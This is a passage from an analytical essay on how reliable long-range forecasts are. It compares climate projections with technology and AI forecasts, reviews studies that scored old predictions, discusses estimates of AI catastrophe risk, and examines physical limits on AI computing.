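Masrani's main argument treats climate prediction as a success, but in an appendix he is much more sceptical of it. He draws on *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), by the statistician Nate Silver, to say that climatologists lack information that weather forecasters have, and that forecasts 80 or 100 years ahead are therefore basically meaningless. He quotes Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher whom Silver interviewed, as saying that complex models with many uncertain variables have never worked. He also cites a 2008 survey in which 94 percent of climate scientists agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19 percent thought models did a good job of projecting sea level fifty years ahead.

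If these forecasts are meaningless, they can't also show that laws make long-range prediction possible. Masrani avoids this contradiction by saying that the IPCC's strongest findings are modest ones, such as that more greenhouse gas will mean more warming. That position is consistent, but such findings don't predict a temperature for any particular year, so the comparison with Halley's Comet no longer holds.

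He concedes more than he needs to. Hausfather and colleagues had already shown that models can project global temperature with useful accuracy for up to 40 years, which counts against Armstrong's sweeping claim. Weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, but the energy balance still constrains the average. We can be confident that January 2050 will be colder than July in Toronto, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular day that month. The scientists in the survey had better reason to doubt projections of sea level, which depend on how ice sheets break up. RealClimate (2025) acknowledges that models have also often disagreed with observations of Arctic sea ice, but describes it as premature to say that climate modelling is in crisis, because ordinary improvements may remove the discrepancies.

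### Forecasts that nobody can test in time

Even a good 40-year record is only indirect evidence about an 80-year forecast. In 2007 the physicist David Stainforth, the statistician Leonard Smith and two colleagues argued that climate models differ from weather models in this respect. Weather forecasters get a result every day and can correct their model, whereas climate modellers make one forecast for conditions that nobody has observed, and other models will have replaced their model by the time the result is known.

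An experiment published by Stainforth and others in 2005 shows why running more models may not help. They varied uncertain settings, many related to clouds and rain, in more than 2,000 runs of one climate model. Versions that simulated the present climate about as well as other leading models had sensitivities from under 2 °C to over 11 °C. The share of runs with a given sensitivity depended on which settings the researchers chose to vary and by how much, so it was not the probability of that sensitivity. The IPCC later narrowed its range with other evidence, such as the climates of the distant past.

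The philosopher Roman Frigg, Smith and two colleagues made a mathematical version of the argument in 2014. They imagined someone forecasting a fish population with an equation that is very slightly wrong. In a chaotic system, forecasters usually run their equation from many slightly different starting points and report the spread of results as probabilities. Here the small error in the equation made those probabilities badly misleading after a few steps, and better starting measurements could not fix the problem. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth used this reasoning to criticise Britain's official 2009 climate projections, which gave probabilities for local conditions in squares 25 kilometres wide as far ahead as the 2080s.

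Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that a few badly behaved equations do not show that small errors usually have such large effects. They are right that the example alone proves little about climate models. Frigg and his colleagues never denied that people are warming the planet. Their objection is strongest for local details such as summer rainfall in one district, where no simple energy balance limits the errors.

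*Escape from Model-Land* (2019), by Erica Thompson and Smith, describes two ways to connect a model's results to the real world. Modellers can repeatedly test the model on events they did not use to build it, or experts can judge where it is likely to fail. Climate modellers can do some of both. Hassler's 2026 review, *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models*, describes methods for checking many simulations against many kinds of observation. Under *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a standard set of tests, a model is suspect if it cannot reproduce the warming since 1950, and it should also match the climate's response to the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Hansen's group predicted the global cooling from that eruption before the cooling occurred. Long-range forecasts of the economic effects of advanced AI, such as those from Epoch AI's GATE, have not yet had comparable tests, so people have to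 rely mostly on judgement when deciding how far to trust them.

### Betz on possibilities

The German philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists who cannot give reliable probabilities should say what is possible. In *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), he explains that they may leave out a real danger if they report only the outcomes they have shown to be possible, but will include wild speculation if they report everything they have not ruled out.

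His solution is to report three groups of outcomes separately: those that scientists have shown to be consistent with what they know, those they have ruled out as inconsistent with it, and those that someone has described but nobody has either confirmed as possible or ruled out. For example, a further sea level rise of 20 centimetres this century belongs in the first group, because the sea has risen 23 centimetres since 1901, according to Earth System Science Data. A rise of 100 metres by 2100 belongs in the second, because melting all the ice on Earth would raise the sea by only about 65 to 70 metres. A rise of about two metres was in the third for years, because glaciologists disagreed about how fast the Antarctic ice could collapse.

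This scheme suits forecasts from physical limits, which also concern what is possible. A ceiling claim puts the outcomes above the ceiling in the group that scientists have ruled out. A successful design, such as Tsiolkovsky's rocket, puts an outcome in the group they have shown to be possible. Drexler's desktop factory is in the third group, since nobody has found a physical law that forbids it or shown that the whole system would work. Placing it there avoids both Smalley's confidence and that of Drexler's more enthusiastic supporters.

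The scheme has two weaknesses. Betz himself pointed out in 2015 that every climate model contains assumptions that scientists know to be false, such as simplified clouds, so it isn't obvious that a model's results are possible at all. He suggested treating models as imperfect but credible descriptions of how the world might be. The second weakness is that a list of possible floods isn't enough for a city to decide how much to spend on a higher sea wall, when it could use the money elsewhere.

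### The technology forecast inside a climate forecast

Every climate projection for 2100 depends on an emissions scenario, which includes a technology forecast. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the seven scenarios that modelling groups will use for the next IPCC report. Researchers produced them with models that combine assumptions about population, economic growth, climate policy and the future cost of technologies (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*).

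The changes since the last set of scenarios show how uncertain such assumptions are. The old highest scenario had people emitting about 126 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year by 2100, while the new one has them emitting 55 billion. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged the old figure implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. As with the solar forecasts of 2010, earlier researchers had not foreseen how cheap clean energy would become. Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for only about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between the old highest scenario and the path that current policies imply. The rest exists because the old scenario was always a worst case rather than a likely outcome. This estimate is uncertain because, as Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* points out, nobody can observe what emissions would have been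 without the progress.

Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, rightly calls the change normal updating. The new scenarios do not alter how much warming a given amount of CO₂ causes, so the change was not an admission that the climate science had been wrong, as some commentators took it to be. But a planner who had treated the old worst case as a prediction would have had to revise that prediction substantially.

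The scenarios at the lower end assume progress in a technology that barely exists at the necessary scale. In each of the pathways that limit warming, people remove between 655 and 2,360 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air by 2150. Today they remove about two billion tonnes a year, almost all of it by planting and managing forests. At that rate, removing even the smaller amount would take more than 300 years. Physics allows much faster removal, but the scenarios also assume that people will achieve it, and no climate model can support that assumption.

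Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios and say that their middle one is not the most likely. The economist Martin Weitzman, quoted in the London Review of Books (2023), put unknown future emissions at the start of a "very long chain of tenuous inferences" about climate damage. Daniel was therefore right that predicting the actual temperature in 2100, rather than the temperature under given emissions, also requires forecasting technology and politics.

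### Point by point

The table compares a climate projection with a ceiling on a technology and with a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

| | Global temperature in 2100 | Ceiling on a technology | Arrival of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing equations | Link gases to temperature, with approximations for clouds | Give a bound, but no expected value | None that link computing power to ability |
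| Past tests | 17 old projections, with up to 40 years of results | Experiments on the underlying laws | None for the event itself |
| Measured variables | Temperature, gases, sea level | Energy, speed, size | Computing power and test scores, but no agreed unit of intelligence |
| Stable mechanisms | CO₂ absorbs infrared as it did in the nineteenth century | The laws stay the same | Developers keep changing their methods |
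| Human choice | Determines emissions | Does not affect the bound | Determines investment, research and regulation |

AI researchers have equations for how a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers use more computing power and data. But they fitted these equations to results instead of deriving them from deeper laws, so in Popper's terms the equations describe trends, although unusually regular ones. Nobody has an equation that predicts from these errors how well a model can do a particular job.

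Human choices and the climate's physical response contribute about equally to uncertainty about the temperature in 2100. Hausfather ran the new scenarios through a simple climate model and found that the central estimate of warming ranged from 1.6 °C in the lowest-warming scenario to 3.3 °C in the highest, a spread of 1.7 °C. Within the highest scenario, uncertainty about how the climate responds gives a range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C, a spread of 1.8 °C. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, the scenario developers' summary, warns that warming could still pass 4 °C by 2100, even though the highest scenario now has lower emissions.

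Masrani is right about the climate's response to a given amount of greenhouse gas, which has no equivalent in AI forecasting. But emissions are no easier to predict from physical laws than spending on AI research, so Daniel is right about those. Physical laws usually give an AI forecaster only an upper limit. A forecaster who wants to follow the climate example has to say which part of the forecast comes from a law, which from a trend, and which from an assumption about human decisions.

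### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

The difference matters most when people put a number on a disaster that has never happened. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential disaster in the next hundred years, and unaligned AI about a 1 in 10 chance. The climate figure drew partly on research into how warming might directly threaten humanity's future, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (2022). Ord presented his numbers as rough personal judgements, correct at best to within a factor of about three.

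The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide government policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar cases in the past, but no past event is similar enough to the arrival of superhuman AI. An astronomer can use physical theory to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI disasters. That leaves personal judgement, and they think a probability based on it makes a guess look like a measurement.

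A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual scoring methods barely penalize people who exaggerate tiny risks. One common score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so someone who says 1 percent when the true risk is 0.01 percent will usually lose only 0.0001 points out of a possible 1, despite being wrong by a factor of a hundred. Experts and skilled forecasters also disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

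Defenders reply that a number is just a clear way to express a belief. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor's article, arguing that "unlikely" could mean anything from 1 to 40 percent and that skilled forecasters have given well-calibrated probabilities for many one-off events. Daniel had likewise told Masrani that decision-makers have to quantify their uncertainty. A government that does nothing about a risk is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost.

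This reply shows why people might want such a number, but it doesn't show that anyone has a reliable one. Alexander's evidence comes mainly from questions settled within about a year. Masrani quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the forecasting tournaments, as saying there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

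But Narayanan and Kapoor's standard would be too strict if it ruled out every probability that involves judgement. The IPCC's experts used judgement to weigh evidence from recent warming, ancient climates and studies of clouds when they set the likely range for climate sensitivity. Readers can put some trust in that range because several independent kinds of evidence point to similar values. Estimates of AI risk rely on far fewer independent checks, so a policy that makes sense if the risk is 10 percent but not if it is 1 percent has weak support. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks, which criminals will attempt with or without advanced AI.

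## How long-range technology forecasts have fared

Today's long-range technology forecasts can't be checked for decades, but many older ones have passed their deadlines, and several researchers have scored them. The share they judged correct ranges from 14 to 76 percent, and much of the difference seems to come from what each researcher counted as correct.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

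The best-known collection of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight judges with scientific backgrounds rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant it hadn't happened yet but still might, and a 5 meant the judge could not imagine what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

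The forecasts the judges rated highest included the pervasive use of computers in business, television broadcasts from satellites straight to homes, and cheap worldwide communication. They rated human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and digging lowest. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications passed, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the steady improvement and falling prices already under way in computing and communications by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

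Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They denied that they were trying to predict the future, but they described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. If everything on their main list of 100 was likelier than that, they should have expected at least 83 to come true. Muehlhauser adds that nobody can tell how good a score of 45 out of 100 is, because nobody in 1967 asked other informed people to judge the same list.

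Some of the Hudson Institute's forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering. The economist John Kay points out that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people didn't want them. He also thinks that anyone in the mid-1960s who projected the past pace of change forward would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

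### Weapons for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much better record. It assesses 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including an Army study, a magazine article and a thriller by an intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists who worked for the US Army graded the statements, each skipping those outside their own field. A forecast counted as true if anyone in any country had successfully tested the predicted system, had offered it for sale, or was using it, even experimentally. The graders could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

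This is a low bar, which Kott and Perconti chose because they wanted to measure whether the technology was ready, and an army may not deploy a finished weapon until it has a war to fight. But some of the forecasts were also easy. One was that sensors covering several bands of the spectrum would be available, and civilian satellites had carried such sensors since 1972. Another was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Two of the sources also disagreed about whether aircraft would carry laser weapons, so one of them was bound to be roughly right.

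As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did better than others. Forecasts about sensing, communications, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons for firing at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that no one had forecast. They say that missing a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one, since an army could face a weapon it never prepared for. The score of 0.76 therefore measures how often the forecasts came true, but does not measure how much of the technology of 2020 the forecasters foresaw.

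### How the test changes the score

Fye and colleagues (2013) applied the strictest test and found the lowest score. They examined a large collection of technology forecasts that each named a year, and counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass if the event came between 2014 and 2026. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, and forecasts for eleven years or more only 14 percent. This test fails a forecast if the technology arrives very early, just as it does if the technology never arrives, whereas Kott and Perconti would have given the early one a full score.

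Two smaller records look better. In 1981 a study of mental health care predicted that nine possible developments would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later Parente and Anderson-Parente found that 13 of the 18 predictions had been right. That is 72 percent, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twenty. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, reports typical errors of one to three years on its ten-year forecasts, though it apparently relies on expert opinion to decide when a technology has arrived.

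*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covers what may be the oldest forecasts that anyone has scored systematically. Fewer than half of these American predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made none. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason for caution when forecasting how AI will change society from an estimate of what it will be able to do.

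| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 by Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | up to 33 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from five sources, 1991–2000 | 20–30 | A working system tested, on sale or in trial use anywhere | average score 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | A large published collection | up to 10 | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
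| Fye and colleagues | The same collection | 11 or more | Within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care, 1981 | 30 | Happened or not, as predicted | 72% |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | various | Fulfilled or on the way by the 1970s | less than half |

### Novelists and professional futurists

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect and check the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He titled his June 2022 post on the results "The track record of futurists seems … fine". Karnofsky was answering people who dismiss long-range AI forecasts because they think futurists have always been laughably wrong. A middling record is enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't show that a reader should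 believe any particular forecast. Epoch AI similarly says that the record of futurists "really doesn't look so bad".

The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed a different group of futurists and was less impressed. He found that most predictions by Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were too vague to score. When Toffler was specific, he tended to describe a trend as important and lasting shortly before it ended. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, was right about half the time. The economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

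Ranking Caplan's perfect score against Yegge's 50 percent requires knowing how hard their predictions were. Betting that next year will look much like this one often wins, but it tells a planner little about new technology. Karnofsky and Luu can both be right because they looked at different people who took different risks.

A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on who grades the predictions. In 2010 Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and three wrong, a better record than independent judges have given any of the bold forecasters above.

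### Why most old forecasts teach so little

Open Philanthropy funds projects that may take decades to produce results, so it wanted to know how much to trust long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to answer this from the historical record but largely gave up, because even the better studies, including those of Albright, Fye, and Kott and Perconti, shared too many of the weaker studies' faults.

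The most common fault is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another was for "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000. That could mean one universal vaccine, which nobody has, or widespread vaccination against several important diseases, which already existed.

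Some old forecasts are precise enough to check. One from 1972 put atmospheric carbon dioxide in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and the actual level was about 370. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. Both were good forecasts of quantities that people already measured and that were changing smoothly. A new technology often has no agreed measure when someone first predicts it, so the forecasts that are easiest to score tend not to be about new technologies.

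Old forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser also found that the people who ran even the most prominent forecasting exercises had apparently never checked the forecasts' accuracy, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

Leaving out vague forecasts can distort a forecaster's accuracy score. Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions, of which 30 are too vague to judge and 40 of the other 70 come true. A scorer who ignores the vague ones will report 57 percent accuracy. If the futurist had stated those 30 clearly enough to judge, the score could have been between 40 and 70 percent.

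Selection is an even bigger problem when people argue from examples. If 200 writers each publish one bold forecast with a 5 percent chance of coming true, about ten will be right. An article about visionaries can feature those ten and leave out the other 190, whose forecasts are mostly out of print. Muehlhauser notes that the selection works in both directions, because people who think long-range forecasting is hopeless collect the famous failures. Articles about visionaries cite Tsiolkovsky's rocket and Clarke's satellites, while skeptics cite Bickerton's argument that nobody could reach the Moon.

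A forecast can also come true by changing what people do. Gordon Moore said that his forecast about chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every manufacturer knew it would fall behind its competitors if it did not match the predicted pace. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use this example to warn that AI forecasts may affect investment and regulation in the same way. This effect, rather than foresight, may explain some of the success of computer forecasts since the 1960s.

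### Accuracy and horizon

The scores in the table can't show how fast accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, because Kott and Perconti's forecasts for 20 to 30 years ahead scored far better than those for under ten years in Fye's collection. Measuring the decline requires studies that apply the same test at several horizons, and few of those go beyond ten years. Long-range forecasting is sometimes said to begin at ten years, although the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* notes that there is no agreed definition.

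The best data on forecasting accuracy cover about one year. They come from the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament that Philip Tetlock helped to run. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters leaned towards the right answer no more often than they would have by chance, while the "superforecasters", the participants with the best records, did much better. According to Open Philanthropy, the superforecasters were also roughly as accurate 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead. Its staff thought this was compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but because the data stop after a year, they are also compatible with a fast decline.

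Tetlock's earlier study of political experts covered forecasts up to about five years ahead. He wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which many people have taken as proof that longer forecasts are worthless. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller gap in accuracy between the shorter and longer forecasts than he had assumed from that phrase.

Tetlock had also asked some of the experts about periods of up to 25 years, the last of which ended in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where specialists had shown no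 advantage in the first few years.

This is some evidence that knowledge can help forecasters 25 years ahead, at least on suitable questions. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, where between 5 and 25 percent of cases would change in 25 years, so always predicting no change would have been right at least three times out of four. Questions about AI are not chosen for slow change, so the finding may not apply to them. The samples were also small and the forecasters were rushed, because in the 1980s and 1990s the researchers hardly expected to find any skill that far ahead.

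There is almost no evidence of how forecasts beyond about 33 years have fared. The press has praised Asimov's 1964 essay on the world of 2014, but Kott and Perconti knew of no numerical score for it. In 1997 Tetlock asked forecasters for the chance of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, and the 100-year question will stay open until 2097.

### Forecasts of AI

The newest scored forecasts of AI come from the 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about the risk of human extinction. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), both groups badly underestimated AI progress.

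| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

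The four surprises in the same direction probably share a cause, so they count less against the forecasters than four independent errors would. Anyone who underestimated how much language models would improve was likely to miss all four. But these forecasters were looking only about three years ahead and could study the existing systems, so their errors cast doubt on the much longer forecasts they made at the same time.

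The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. Superforecasters were also too optimistic, but by less. The contrast fits the older studies, in which people overestimated physical technologies more often than computing.

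Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than someone who simply assumed that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the assumption that the trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, and simple assumptions do well on such questions.

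The institute had also hoped to use these results to decide whose long-term views deserve more trust. It compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest. The AI experts' better results on the four AI questions are therefore a poor reason to prefer their higher estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters' lower one. More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then, which usually means AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1 percent, and experts put it at 9 percent.

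Sarma and colleagues point out that no outcome has yet settled any forecast of when AGI will arrive, so researchers can only compare the forecasts with one another. In a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of AI, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Nobody knows whether the new dates are more accurate, but an estimate that can move by 13 years in one year should have very wide error bars.

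### What the record says about forecasts from limits

These studies mix different kinds of claim. The table below separates three claims implied by each of seven forecasts: that the technology is possible, that people will build or use it, and that they will do so by a certain date. The sorting and the answers about possibility and arrival are the author's own.

| Forecast | Possible? | Arrived? | On time? |
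|---|---|---|---|
| Pervasive business use of computers by 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite broadcasts to homes by 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear explosives for mining and digging by 2000 | Yes | For a while, in the Soviet Union | No, according to Albright's judges |
| Human hibernation for months by 2000 | Unknown | Not yet | No |
| Robotic ground vehicles as scouts by 2020 | Yes | Yes, at least as working systems | Yes, according to nearly all the graders |
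| General immunisation by 2000 | Depends on the meaning | Depends on the meaning | Depends on the meaning |
| AI gold-medal performance in mathematics by 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though forecasters thought it very unlikely |

Kahn and Wiener's forecast about nuclear explosives shows why the columns matter. As a claim about what was possible, it was already correct when they made it, and they knew this because the United States had used a nuclear bomb in 1962 to dig a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert. The Soviet Union later set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes before it stopped in 1988. Albright's judges still gave the forecast one of their worst ratings, presumably because the practice never became normal.

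None of the seven is only a claim that something is possible, because a forecast needs a deadline to be scored. When a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote this as a plain statement that the technology would be available. This let them grade the forecast, but it also turned a conditional projection into a prediction. An exploratory engineer who said only that a machine could work would have been either excluded from such a study or marked down for not predicting that someone would build it.

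Among the three main studies, success rates were lower when the test was stricter. The rate was 76 percent when a working example anywhere was enough, 45 percent when judges looked for a good prediction that had materialised, and 14 percent when a distant event had to happen close to a stated year. This fits the idea that it is easier to foresee what is possible than when it will happen. But the studies also differ in subjects, periods and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

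The gap in forecast accuracy between information and physical technologies is a bigger problem for forecasters who start from limits. In the 1990s, physicists understood the laws governing guns and vehicles at least as well as those governing sensors and networks, yet forecasts about guns and vehicles did worse. The US Navy, for example, spent about 15 years developing a gun that fires shells with electromagnetic force instead of gunpowder. Test guns worked, but the barrels wore out quickly, and the Navy stopped funding the project in 2021. If Albright is right, forecasts about computing did well because cost and performance improved steadily, a trend that forecasters can't derive from the laws of physics.

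To score forecasts from limits properly, someone would have to collect every published design of a certain kind from a certain period, such as all the spacecraft that engineers proposed in the 1950s, including the forgotten ones. Judges would then mark separately whether each design's calculations hold up and whether anyone built something that did the same job. Von Braun's Mars gliders would fail the first test, and Clarke's satellites would pass both. None of the studies above includes such a collection, so the success rate of exploratory engineering is still unknown.

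## Physical limits and the future of AI computing

As Bengio argued, the human brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible. It also shows how small and energy-efficient a thinking machine could be, since a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, less than a busy laptop. Forecasters have used the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI needs and how much better AI software could become.

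### What the brain does with 20 watts

The Landauer limit caps the number of bits a brain can erase. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 joules a second is enough for at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

erasures a second. The brain probably makes far fewer, because neurons spend many thousands of times the minimum on each signal they send.

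In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. One way is to count the signals that reach the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, so allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Another way is to scale up from a part that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina. Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10²¹.

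He used the Landauer limit as a rough check on the top of the range. It can't be more than that, because it limits how much information the brain can erase, not how many operations a digital computer needs to imitate it. Simulating every molecule in a cup of tea would take an enormous number of operations, even though the tea computes nothing. The limit is relevant only if the brain's useful work consists of steps that each erase some information, which is plausible but unproven.

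Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100, already on sale in 2022, matches the brain's raw computing but uses 35 times as much power. If matching the brain requires 10¹⁷ operations a second, it would take a hundred H100s, and if it requires 10²¹, it would take a million.

Nobody has a program that can run a human-level mind on an H100. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) assumes that suitable algorithms exist, and argues that AI could therefore still advance greatly after computing power reaches its physical limit. The assumption is reasonable, but a forecaster can't infer from it how hard the algorithms are to find or when anyone will find them.

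### Forethought's estimate of the headroom

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough discussion note from the research organisation Forethought, is the most explicit attempt to measure how far AI is from its limits. It adds up the possible gains from software, chip design and chip production to estimate how much further effective compute could grow. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. The estimate leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

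| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | Human learning, an assumed training run and judgement |
| Chips of the present kind | about 2 | An estimate by Epoch AI |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | about 6 | The Landauer limit and an assumption about arithmetic |
| Chip production powered on Earth | about 5 | Sunlight and an assumed share for AI |
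| Chip production using all the Sun's output | about 14 | The Sun's power and the same assumed share |

Software improvements alone would raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. Better chips would bring the total to 18, and more chips would bring it to 23 with energy captured on Earth or 32 with all the Sun's energy.

The chip calculation is short enough to repeat. At room temperature the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, and Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for the steps in between. Therefore

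(3 × 10²⁰) / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule

Forethought takes present chips to manage about 10¹³, so the headroom is a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Only one of these numbers, the 3 × 10²⁰, comes from physics. The 10 is an assumption about how future chips will do arithmetic. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them discard information. If the best practical circuit erased 1,000 bits per operation, the headroom would shrink to 4.5 orders of magnitude. If designers used reversible logic, it could be larger than 6.5. The figure for present chips is also a little high. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers achieves about 1.4 × 10¹², which would raise the headroom to 7.3. The result is still fairly robust, because the gap is at least ten-thousandfold in each of these cases.

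For chip production, Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people now capture. Together, these increases could power about 300,000 times as many chips of the same efficiency. The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 trillion watts, so AI would use about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, a little over 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In Epoch AI's GATE model, computers can use almost the same share. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but both shares are judgements. Capturing the Sun's whole output would multiply the supply by another billion.

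### Where the software figure comes from

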